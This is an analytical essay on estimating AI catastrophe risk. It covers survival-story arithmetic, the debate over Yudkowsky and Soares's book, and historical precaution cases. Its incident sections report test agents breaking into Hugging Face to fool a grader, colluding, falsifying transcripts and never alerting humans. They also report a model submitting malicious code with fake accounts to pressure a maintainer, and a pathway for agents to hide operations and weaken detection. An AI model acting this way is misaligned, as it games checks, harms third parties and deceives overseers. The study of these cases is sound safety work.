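Most estimates start from the disaster and ask what would have to go wrong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from humanity's survival and ask what would have to go right. (Cappelen and Hawthorne also worked on the argument about the rock climber.) They find four main possibilities, which they call survival stories:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
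- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any system that does have such goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a complete loss of human autonomy as destruction. To get a figure, one estimates the chance that each story fails, supposing that those before it have already failed, and multiplies the four. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. These are some of their examples:

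| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Someone who trusts alignment most | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The first four columns give each story's chance of success. Because the failures multiply, moderate disagreements about each story become enormous disagreements about the total. A person who puts every story's chance between 5% and 25% ends up with a range from about 32% to 81%. (The preprint gives the lower figure as 24%, but 0.75⁴ is 0.316.)

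Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is overconfident, because each story has its own difficulty. Companies are investing heavily in AI and attracting talent to it, and a ban would need worldwide agreement that each country has a reason to break. Powerful systems may compete with people for resources. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, since small risks accumulate. They conclude that the probability of destruction is at least about 5%. Even someone who puts the combined chance of the two plateaus at 80% can stay below 5% only by putting the combined chance of alignment and oversight at 75% or more.

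Because of this long horizon, their results are not comparable with the tournament's, which stopped at 2100. A sceptic could accept a 6.25% risk over several thousand years and still put the risk this century well under 1%.

The method is useful for people who doubt H, because they have to say why they expect to survive. Pinker would rely mostly on the technical plateau and LeCun on alignment and oversight, and they would have to defend these separately. But splitting a question into four doesn't supply evidence for the answers. Humanity is safe from an alien invasion if there are no aliens within reach, if they can't make the journey, if they are friendly or if people can fight them off. Giving each of these a 50% chance also produces a 6.25% risk of catastrophe, but that figure would be a poor basis for a defence budget.

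### Objections and the reply

The researcher Rory Svarc disputes the case against the third story in *Defending Alignment*. Cappelen and colleagues argue that AI systems will have goals that conflict with people's and will seek power to achieve them. Svarc answers that nation-states also have conflicting goals, and nobody infers from this alone that they will destroy humanity. He adds that a father can want some money and influence for his children without wanting ever more of both. Like Thorstad, he finds no defence of the stronger claim the argument needs, which is that an AI's best plan would usually be to pursue power even if this destroyed humanity. He also thinks the evidence of misaligned systems is too mild, citing a case where a language model asked a needless question before solving an equation.

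In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that states hold back partly because they can hurt one another, whereas people may have no way to deter a superintelligence. They also cite newer experiments in which models deceived their testers. But they concede a good deal on the main point when they say the desire for power only has to lower the chance of alignment by a few percentage points. That drop matters little to someone who began as an optimist. If alignment has a 90% chance and the other three stories have 50% each, the danger is 1.25%, and lowering alignment to 85% raises it only to about 1.9%.

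The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the list of stories may be incomplete. For example, many superintelligent systems might exist, all misaligned, and each might stop the others from taking over. Leaving out a story makes the danger look larger than it is, so he treats the method's estimate as an upper bound. Arguments like Carlsmith's, which list the steps to one kind of disaster, give a lower bound because they leave out other kinds. Dung recommends using both methods. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

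Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but expect the error to be small. They compare the method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. The friend might stay away for some reason other than illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, but it would be odd if the real reason were something else entirely. This comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is, because we know from experience why friends miss parties and have no experience of a civilisation surviving superintelligence. Both of Dung's bounds are also calculated from estimated probabilities, so they limit the error from missing stories but not the error from bad estimates.

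Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows that one unknown story with a 50% chance of success would cut the moderate optimist's 6.25% to about 3.1%, and four such stories would cut it to 0.39%. Since nobody knows how many unknown stories there are, he doubts that the total can have any definite value.

Grossi also gives an argument for a higher figure. People would probably use AI to watch over powerful AI, which works only if the watching systems are aligned, so these methods fail if alignment has failed. If they make up half of all oversight methods, the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%, and the danger rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Counting a ban as one more crude method of oversight brings it to 10.4%. But Cappelen and colleagues asked for the chance of oversight given that alignment has failed, so anyone who answered carefully has already allowed for this. Grossi's example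 shows that 50% is not a neutral answer, since applying it to different lists of stories can give results from 0.39% to 10.4%.

These totals can also mislead people deciding on a ban, because a ban is itself one of the four stories. A person who expects governments to impose one will report a lower risk, which then looks like a reason not to impose it. The relevant figure is the risk without a ban. For the moderate optimist this is 0.5³, or 12.5%, and a ban with an even chance of success would halve it.

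Grossi adds that a failed attempt at a ban could make things worse. Research might lose its funding, AI might become powerful anyway by improving itself, and people would have to control it with outdated methods. Suppose a failed ban lowers the chance of oversight from 50% to 25%. If the moderate optimist's other figures stay the same, trying for a ban reduces the danger only if the chance of success is more than one in three.

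## Experiments, incidents and whether the AI hypothesis can be tested

People who can't agree on a forecast may still change their minds when they see what AI systems do. Developers and governments test these systems constantly, and in July 2026 some of the systems attacked real companies and people during tests. Yudkowsky and Soares already claim, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* on their book's website, that theory and evidence both suggest that superintelligence "would straightforwardly be global suicide". Critics reply that their theory is so loose that no observation made beforehand could refute it.

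### The book's argument

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has four main premises:

1. Engineers grow AI systems and do not design them.
2. Training does not fix which goals a system ends up with.
3. A superintelligence with goals of its own would win a conflict with humanity.
4. The method for making it safe has to work the first time, because people can test it beforehand only on weaker systems.

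Kraus explains that engineers build a language model by arranging billions of numbers in a repetitive structure and running a fairly simple procedure that adjusts them to fit trillions of words. After some months the numbers produce useful behaviour, but nobody can look at them and work out what the model will do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will affect its behaviour.

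The second premise uses "goal" in a modest sense. The chess program Stockfish has the goal of winning only in the sense that it defends its pieces, lays traps and usually wins. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any system trained to succeed at hard tasks to become goal-directed in this sense, but not to acquire the goal its makers intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, and people ended up craving ice cream. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might acquire some other goal that leads it to behave helpfully in training but quite differently once it has more power. Their claim that such a goal would almost certainly leave no place for human beings is the disputed hypothesis, H.

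They support the third premise by comparing humanity's position to that of "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. Electronic switches are much faster than neurons, so a machine might think thousands of times faster than a person. It could also copy itself in minutes. Three chapters are about Sable, a fictional AI that escapes from its developers, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants.

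The fourth premise is about engineering. Most machines become safe because people watch them fail and fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI will at some point become strong enough to kill everyone, and that a failure after that point can't be fixed. They compare the problem to building a space probe, whose defects may appear only after launch, and to computer security, where an intelligent opponent searches for a weakness the designers missed.

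### Why little evidence can exist beforehand

Good behaviour in 10,000 tests wouldn't show that a model is friendly. A hostile model that was too weak to win would also behave well, because an attack would fail and its developers would retrain it. S.K., who annotated a critique of the book line by line on LessWrong, points out that no present model could survive without people, so none has anything to gain by destroying them. A better test would be to see whether a model takes over when given the chance, but offering a real chance is too dangerous, and a capable model may recognise a fake one.

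The first two premises are about present training methods, so anyone with access to models can test whether they still pursue what their makers intended when circumstances change, and whether this gets better or worse as models become more capable. But if the fourth premise is true, they can't directly test whether a method that works on weak systems will keep working on one that could win.

Engineers can't test a new Mars lander on Mars before sending it either, but they can rely on physics that holds on both Earth and Mars. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers have no comparable theory of how goals form. A good theory could replace some of the missing tests. Without one, the fourth premise is equally a reason to distrust reassuring results and alarming results from weak systems.

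### The complaint that the theory makes no risky predictions

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) give the most direct reply to the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs, and they write that their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes falsifiable predictions about AI systems that precede superintelligence, rather than for a hostile superintelligence as proof, and they say the book offers none.

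Every day millions of people use AI in situations its training never covered, and developers keep giving it new tools. Barnett and colleagues think the theory most naturally predicts that people would catch models plotting to kill everyone, yet this rarely, if ever, happens. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model trained repeatedly to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its goals are. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could likewise suspect a coworker who brings cookies to the office of poisoning them, but that this suspicion is implausible without a specific reason for it.

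As evidence, the book's online appendix lists models that, in artificial scenarios, resorted to blackmail or let a person die to save themselves, a model that cheated at coding, antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok, and chatbots that flattered their users or fed their delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is what one would expect of AI with "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues object that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are familiar human behaviour. They argue that if the list supports any theory, it is that AI has human drives. The behaviour is also rare.

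They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like an upbringing. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

Finally, they expect AI to become safe the way cars and planes did. There are many stages between a powerless system and one that could take over the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't wipe out humanity. AI systems will pass through similar stages, and people will be able to find and correct problems as they do. OpenAI's models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without any single solution to alignment, because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

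### Counter-replies

Whether an AI's drives are human or alien may matter less than either side supposes. S.K. mentions that several chatbots developed an odd fascination with spirals, which is hard to call human. But H requires only that AI have goals hostile to human survival, and those need not be strange. As a commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay observes, a superintelligent person would also be dangerous, because other people don't share all of that person's preferences. Showing that a model blackmails people for human reasons is therefore a weak defence.

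Another commenter disputes the contrast with evolution. Developers can reach every connection in a network, but they do so through a simple scoring rule and a standard procedure for updating the numbers, both short enough to fit in a genome. This seems right, since developers can change every number without knowing which changes produce which goals. But the objection doesn't show that the ice cream analogy holds, because it leaves open how closely the resulting goals match the scoring rule.

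A third reply is that some dangerous behaviour can't appear until systems are capable of it. For example, a model can't fake good behaviour during training unless it can detect that it is in training. This explains why evidence might be missing even if H is true, but it isn't evidence for H.

Critics who call the AI hypothesis unfalsifiable face the same charge. Someone who thinks that present methods will produce manageable AI expects mostly friendly chatbots and some misbehaviour, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. If the two views imply the same predictions until superintelligence arrives, no observation before then can refute one without refuting the other. Both sides then have to rely on the strength of their arguments and on what they already thought likely.

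That reply defends H as an open possibility, but it does much less to justify near certainty about H. An astronomer who is sure that an asteroid will hit the Earth next year should be able to say where to point a telescope tonight. Similarly, anyone who understands how artificial minds form well enough to be 99% sure of the outcome should be able to predict something surprising about the minds that already exist.

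Reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its makers wanted, is sometimes offered as a prediction of this kind, but researchers knew about it before MIRI was founded. A commenter on the same essay cites *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for heading towards a goal but didn't penalise it for heading away, so it learned to ride in circles.

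### How far an observation can move a sceptic

The odds of H after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by the observation's Bayes factor, which is its probability if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. An observation that is 20 times as likely if H is true as if it is false would move a believer who started at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) to odds of 20 to 1, or about 95%. The same observation would move a sceptic who started at 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) to odds of 20 to 999, or about 2%.

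The ban in the earlier examples breaks even at a probability of 2.2%, or odds of about 1 to 44. Even after such a striking observation, the sceptic should narrowly reject the ban, because reaching those odds from 1 to 999 requires evidence that multiplies the odds by 999/44, or about 23.

| Probability of H beforehand | After a factor of 20 | Factor needed to reach 2.2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 95% | None |
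| 1% | 17% | About 2 |
| 0.1% | 2% | About 23 |
| One in a million | 0.002% | About 23,000 |

A factor of 23 is hard to get. Even an observation that is certain if H is true would need a probability of less than 4.4% if H is false. Suppose the chance of seeing some model attempt blackmail in a test is 90% if H is true and 60% if it is false. The factor is then 1.5. Eight independent observations of that strength would give a factor of about 26, but cases of misbehaviour in models trained by similar methods aren't independent.

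This arithmetic also limits how selectively people can use the evidence. If friendly behaviour is equally likely whether or not H is true, then so is unfriendly behaviour, and neither is evidence about H. Yudkowsky and Soares can treat friendliness as nearly worthless evidence and misbehaviour as important only if misbehaviour is uncommon whether or not H is true. If some kind of misbehaviour has a 20% chance of occurring when H is true and a 1% chance when H is false, seeing it multiplies the odds of H by 20. Not seeing it multiplies them by 0.8/0.99, or about 0.81, which is a slight reason to doubt H. Barnett and colleagues count millions of friendly conversations as evidence against H, so they should likewise accept that some kinds of misbehaviour would be evidence for it.

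Evidence that systems are misaligned in some milder way can also raise the probability of H only so far. Suppose an experiment proved that present training methods can leave a system with goals its makers didn't intend. H implies this milder claim, so a person's new probability for H would be their old one divided by the probability they had given the milder claim. A sceptic who had thought the milder claim 50% likely would go from 0.1% to 0.2%. To reach 2.2%, the sceptic would have to have thought it only 4.5% likely, and anyone who had heard of the circling bicycle should have put it much higher. Experiments that demonstrate mild misalignment, however convincing, will therefore never persuade most sceptics of H.

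### Three unsettled questions

Kraus thinks the book leaves open how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. Evidence about the difficulty of alignment bears on P(H), while evidence about the other two questions mostly bears on P(C given H).

On the difficulty of alignment, Kraus points out that evolution had no engineer who watched over it, stopped it now and then, ran clever tests and made changes. AI developers do all of this, and may be able to use AI to help them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI capable of solving the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good alignment proposals from bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out that near-future systems will be both clever enough to contribute something useful and safe enough to work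 with.

Kraus finds the story of Sable unrealistic about the period before superintelligence. Sable's developers do almost no safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and nobody suspects an AI even after a plague that lasts for years. Real societies might react to earlier and smaller disasters. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks. Kraus says it would take a separate book to assess that claim.

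### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes their findings from about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another.

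The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the test's makers, 30 to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

Most of the agents that joined the attack did it mainly to learn enough about the automatic grader to fool it, not to steal answers. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it, but they believed the grader would check how they had obtained it. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI's grader never made.

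Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One went ahead anyway, reasoning that the task was impossible and its "peers" were taking part. A few showed some restraint. One agent refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, which it regarded as manipulation. Across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

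Someone who accepts the book's second premise would expect systems to pursue a passing grade in ways their makers didn't want. So would Barnett and colleagues, who name reward hacking among the most plausible future risks. The scale and organisation of the attack are harder to reconcile with the view that misbehaviour is rare and easily corrected. Agents assigned one another jobs and falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts.

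The incident counts more heavily against another objection. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of the book, argues that language models predict but do not act towards goals, and that the parts of AI agents that set goals and make plans are conventional software that engineers understand. The agents spent days organising a project nobody had asked for, which is strong evidence against this.

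Other findings fit poorly with H. The agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people, as opposed to the grader, and nothing in the transcripts suggests that they wanted to harm anyone. Some agreed to risk failing their own tasks, or to end their own runs, to get information for the other agents. An AI that valued its own survival or success above everything else wouldn't have done that. An AI that made such sacrifices might still be dangerous if it valued the success of other AI systems above the wishes of people.

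Even people who worry about AI had not expected all this. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), written by one of the three investigators, lists five things she was wrong about when the investigation began, including the scale of the cooperation and the effort that agents put into altering records. So the incident was probably far from certain even if H is true. If we guess that it had a 30% chance of happening by now with H true and a 10% chance with H false, it multiplies the odds of H by 3. The sceptic's probability for H would rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, and they would still reject the ban, while someone who started at 1% would rise to 2.9% and accept it.

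The investigation also leaves the factor uncertain because it did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single research model that OpenAI never intended to release. An OpenAI researcher said that agents had learned in training to work together in some situations. Their cooperation might therefore be a trained habit applied in the wrong place, which developers could correct, rather than a goal that emerged by itself.

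### The replay study

Later that month, a second incident happened while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking skills with internet access. In its incident report, quoted in Willison (2026), AISI counted 19 cases in 122 attempts in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs, with the company's usual cyber safeguards turned off. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

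In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether the model's behaviour could be excused because it thought the original test was a game. They ran models in simulated copies of the test, read the models' reasoning and asked them directly what the test allowed. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

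If the model had sincerely and reasonably believed that nobody was real, its attacks would be no more likely if H is true than if it is false. The replay weakens that excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. They add that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor, since someone reading the reasoning may be misled about why a model acted.

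Both sides in the debate over the book can explain this result. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that training had rewarded success at the task, which outweighed concern for other people when the two conflicted. Barnett and colleagues could point out that people also find bad reasons to believe what suits them. The experiment supports the claim that a model can state a rule correctly and still break it, which matters for alignment. It provides no sign that the model has a lasting goal of harming people.

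Newer models attacked less often. Barnett and colleagues would predict this, because developers saw a problem and had a chance to correct it. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason. The newer models may have been better trained or better at noticing that they were in a test.

If better training explains the whole improvement, the result is evidence that iteration works, at least for this kind of misbehaviour. If awareness of the test explains it, the result is little evidence for or against H, because friendly and hostile models would both behave well when they suspected a test. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by comparing only runs in which the model showed no sign of suspecting a test. If the newer models attacked less in those runs too, training would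 be the better explanation. The comparison would become less reliable as models learned to leave such suspicions out of their written reasoning.

Records of ordinary use could provide a further check, because real work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Anthropic searched a large set of records after four other incidents, in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation but had internet access by mistake. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts for closer review by Claude. Anthropic reported that the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This supports the claim that severe misbehaviour is rare, although the company was examining its own product and used that product to do it.

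### Whether people could survive a misaligned system

The incidents also bear on what would happen if H were true. Kraus hoped that other AI agents would resist a takeover, but Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that the agents might cooperate with one another and exclude people. At Hugging Face, the agents cooperated and none of them warned a person. That is evidence for the book's third premise, though most were copies of one model with similar tasks. Agents from rival companies with different goals might have less reason to help one another.

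Kraus also suggested using cheap language models to watch more powerful ones, and the investigation was itself a small trial of AI as a monitor. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It helped them learn far more than they could have alone. But it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

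Other evidence favours the people who expect humanity to cope. Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access on 13 July, and within about six weeks outside investigators had published a detailed account, whereas in Sable's story nobody works out that an AI is responsible. The agents could also break into a company but could not resist being stopped, which is the sort of intermediate stage that Barnett and colleagues described. Finding AI at such a stage makes a sudden jump from harmless to unstoppable somewhat less likely.

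The Reason review offers a broader argument for human survival. Markets, societies and ecosystems react to any intervention, and some of their behaviour can't be predicted faster than it happens. A superintelligence that tried to control the world would meet the same obstacles as human planners. The July incidents provide almost no evidence about this, because no agent was trying to control anything larger than a company's computers. The argument also shows only that an AI couldn't foresee everything, and an AI could do enormous damage without perfect foresight.

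Cotra describes how intermediate stages might fail to give people enough warning. Agents could first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect it. They could then recruit newer and more capable models, while the company handed over more of its work to them. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on the same models. She thinks the July agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people instead of a grader. If later agents do try to fool people, their power could grow gradually while their failures became harder to see, leaving developers with fewer to learn from.

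Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. This is an impression rather than a measurement, since nobody knows how much more would have to happen before a takeover. A commenter on her essay suggests that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to finish their tasks, and that they hid information and influenced the grader because it helped. That explanation doesn't require hostility, but neither does Cotra's sequence of events, which requires only that agents keep pursuing an unapproved aim after they have learned to hide it.

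At the end of August 2026, Cotra also predicted that the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation of this kind within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. Barnett and colleagues had asked for falsifiable predictions, and this is one, though it concerns agents' capabilities rather than their goals.

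## How past precautions against disputed dangers turned out

Tests of today's AI systems have not settled whether H is true, so both sides also appeal to history. Advocates of precaution point to asbestos, which kept killing people for a century after the first warnings, while opponents point to feared harms that never occurred. In each historical case, H stands for the claim people disputed at the time.

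### Missed warnings and false alarms

The best-known collection of missed warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which covers 14 hazards. The first reports of radiation injuries date from 1896. The first credible warning about asbestos came in 1898, but Britain did not ban it completely until 1999. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some people treat this record as inductive evidence for precautionary principles. They argue that regulators have so often waited too long for proof that they should stop insisting on it.

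The European Environment Agency's second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added cases such as leaded petrol. In its closing chapters, the agency counts 34 case studies across both volumes, only five of which describe precautionary action. One is France's 1999 ban on the pesticide Gaucho. In three others, regulators acted quickly, but only after four to seven people had developed very rare cancers or lost fertility. Public health scientists warned about leaded petrol in 1925, and the industry then kept a near monopoly on research into its dangers until the 1970s. Evidence for H can therefore be lacking because the people best placed to look for it did not want to find it.

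The 2013 volume also includes the most careful study of false alarms. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, mostly from four works by other writers. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later research gave at least "high confidence" (67 to 95%) that the danger did not exist. Four cases passed:

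- the 1976 US vaccination campaign against swine flu
- a 1977 US rule that required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- US regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs
- a US decision in 1971 to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and the science was still unsettled in another third. The rest included scares that never led to regulation, such as the supposed link between the measles vaccine and autism.

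Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their numbers support a weaker claim. About a third of the 88 cases, or 29, were real risks, so among the cases with a clear answer there were about seven real risks for every false alarm. If all the unsettled cases eventually proved harmless, false alarms would slightly outnumber real risks. Their definition also ignores cost, and a precaution against a real danger can still be a mistake if it costs too much. They count acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some high-altitude forests in the eastern United States, but that does not show that protecting those forests was worth the cost of the controls.

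### The selection problem

These collections don't show how often warnings are right. The European agency chose hazards now known to be real. If 14 out of 20 such warnings from scientists in the twentieth century were right, governments should nearly always have listened, but if 14 out of 2,000 were right, governments could reasonably have ignored most of them. The list of false alarms has the opposite bias because it came largely from critics of regulation, although the two people who then judged the cases were sympathetic to precaution.

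Successful precautions are also hard to recognise. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and prevent botulism, can form chemicals in the body that cause cancer. In 1978, US regulators made producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound that blocks the reaction, but did not ban nitrites. Average nitrite levels in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of their earlier level. Two critics later called the episode one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times. They may be wrong, but nobody can identify the people who would otherwise have developed cancer.

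Every history of disputed dangers comes from survivors, so it cannot include a case in which people ignored a warning and everyone died. Examining a few cases closely cannot tell us how often ignored warnings end in catastrophe, but it can show what people knew when they decided and whether they decided sensibly.

### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a flu virus related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. One of them died after an overnight march. The disputed danger was that this virus would cause a pandemic by the following winter. Blood tests suggested that it had spread among 200 to 500 recruits, but investigators found no such spread anywhere else. Many specialists believed that pandemics came about every eleven years, and the last had been in 1968.

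Neustadt and Fineberg reconstructed the decision for the next administration in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). Most of the outside experts who met in March 1976 put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but they did not tell one another their figures. David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), then wrote a memorandum that described a "strong possibility". Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans that year. In less than a week, the argument no longer included P(H) or P(C given H). Mathews had treated an unlikely pandemic as certain and assumed it would be as deadly as the one in 1918, though few of the experts expected that.

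President Gerald Ford announced that the government would offer the vaccine to everyone in the country, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccination began on 1 October. Officials stopped it on 16 December, after about 45 million people had received a dose, because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review of the history, puts the increase at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 cases. Between 3% and 10% of patients with the syndrome die, according to *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination*. If the vaccine caused the extra cases, it probably killed between 14 and 45 people, and the pandemic it was meant to protect against never came.

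The decision to prepare for a pandemic was still defensible. Hansen and Tickner report that the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half the harm from a similar pandemic, spending $135 million was worthwhile if the probability of one exceeded about 4%, using the 1957 losses, or 7%, using those of 1968. Both figures are within the range the experts had in mind. Thirty years later, Sencer and J. Donald Millar defended the programme in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), arguing that it is better to overreact than to do too little when lives are at stake. They add that if the virus had been spreading, the protection from vaccination would have far outweighed the small risk of paralysis.

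Neustadt and Fineberg mainly object that Sencer combined several decisions into one. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters they needed to produce more, so the government had to decide within about two weeks whether to order the vaccine, but it could decide later whether to inject it. At the March meeting, Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, asked what evidence would lead them to store the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered him.

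Sencer's staff rejected stockpiling the vaccine because it took two weeks to give protection, and in that time flu could spread through a city and reach others by air. That was a good argument about a fast outbreak, but the plan made no provision for months passing with no sign of the virus, which is what happened. Ford kept going because his advisers told him that a pandemic was still possible, and they had never specified what would justify stopping. The programme eventually ended because of the vaccine's side effects.

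Neustadt and Fineberg recommend that officials state in advance what evidence would make them change course, and what they would do instead. They also want experts to put numbers on their judgements, because two people who give different numbers have to explain why. Sencer had been proud of refusing to give a number. Following the advice takes almost no money or effort, and people on either side of the disagreement about H can do it.

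### Particle colliders and black holes

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that the collisions might destroy the Earth. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* considered whether they could create a black hole that swallowed ordinary matter, create a particle called a strangelet that converted ordinary matter into another form, or cause empty space to collapse into a lower-energy state. The review found no reason for delay. The fears returned in 2008 with the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory.

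The evidence for H was weak. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC cannot make black holes. Some speculative theories with extra dimensions allow it, but physicists expect such holes to evaporate at once. However, nobody has observed a black hole evaporating, so critics could reasonably ask for a better guarantee. The precaution they wanted, leaving the machine switched off, would have idled a laboratory with a budget of over $900 million a year and prevented discoveries such as the Higgs boson in 2012.

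Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, gave an argument that works even if black holes don't evaporate. Cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have been producing collisions like those in the LHC for billions of years:

1. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second.
2. The Earth has a surface of 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and is 4.5 billion years old, so more than 3 × 10²² of them have hit it.
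3. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors was expected to record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its lifetime.
4. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes, and the Sun, which is much larger, about a billion.

The comparison is incomplete because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the LHC could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answer that an electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth even if a cosmic ray had made it. An uncharged one would stop inside a white dwarf or a neutron star, because these are extremely dense. If such black holes grew quickly, they would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

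This argument gave the two sides a shared premise. Even someone who distrusted theories of black holes could agree that cosmic rays exist and that old stars are still there. Common ground mattered because there were hardly any neutral experts to consult. Four of the five reviewers worked in CERN's own theory division. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, points out that every potential expert witness had a personal stake, either in a scientific career or in their own survival. No judge ever ruled on whether the machine was safe. A US federal court dismissed one lawsuit for lack of jurisdiction, and CERN has legal immunity in its host countries.

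Ord and colleagues accept that the cosmic-ray argument is strong but warn that any argument may contain a mistake. An influential analysis for RHIC used about 30 steps to estimate that the danger from strangelets was less than two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of an error somewhere was 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk.

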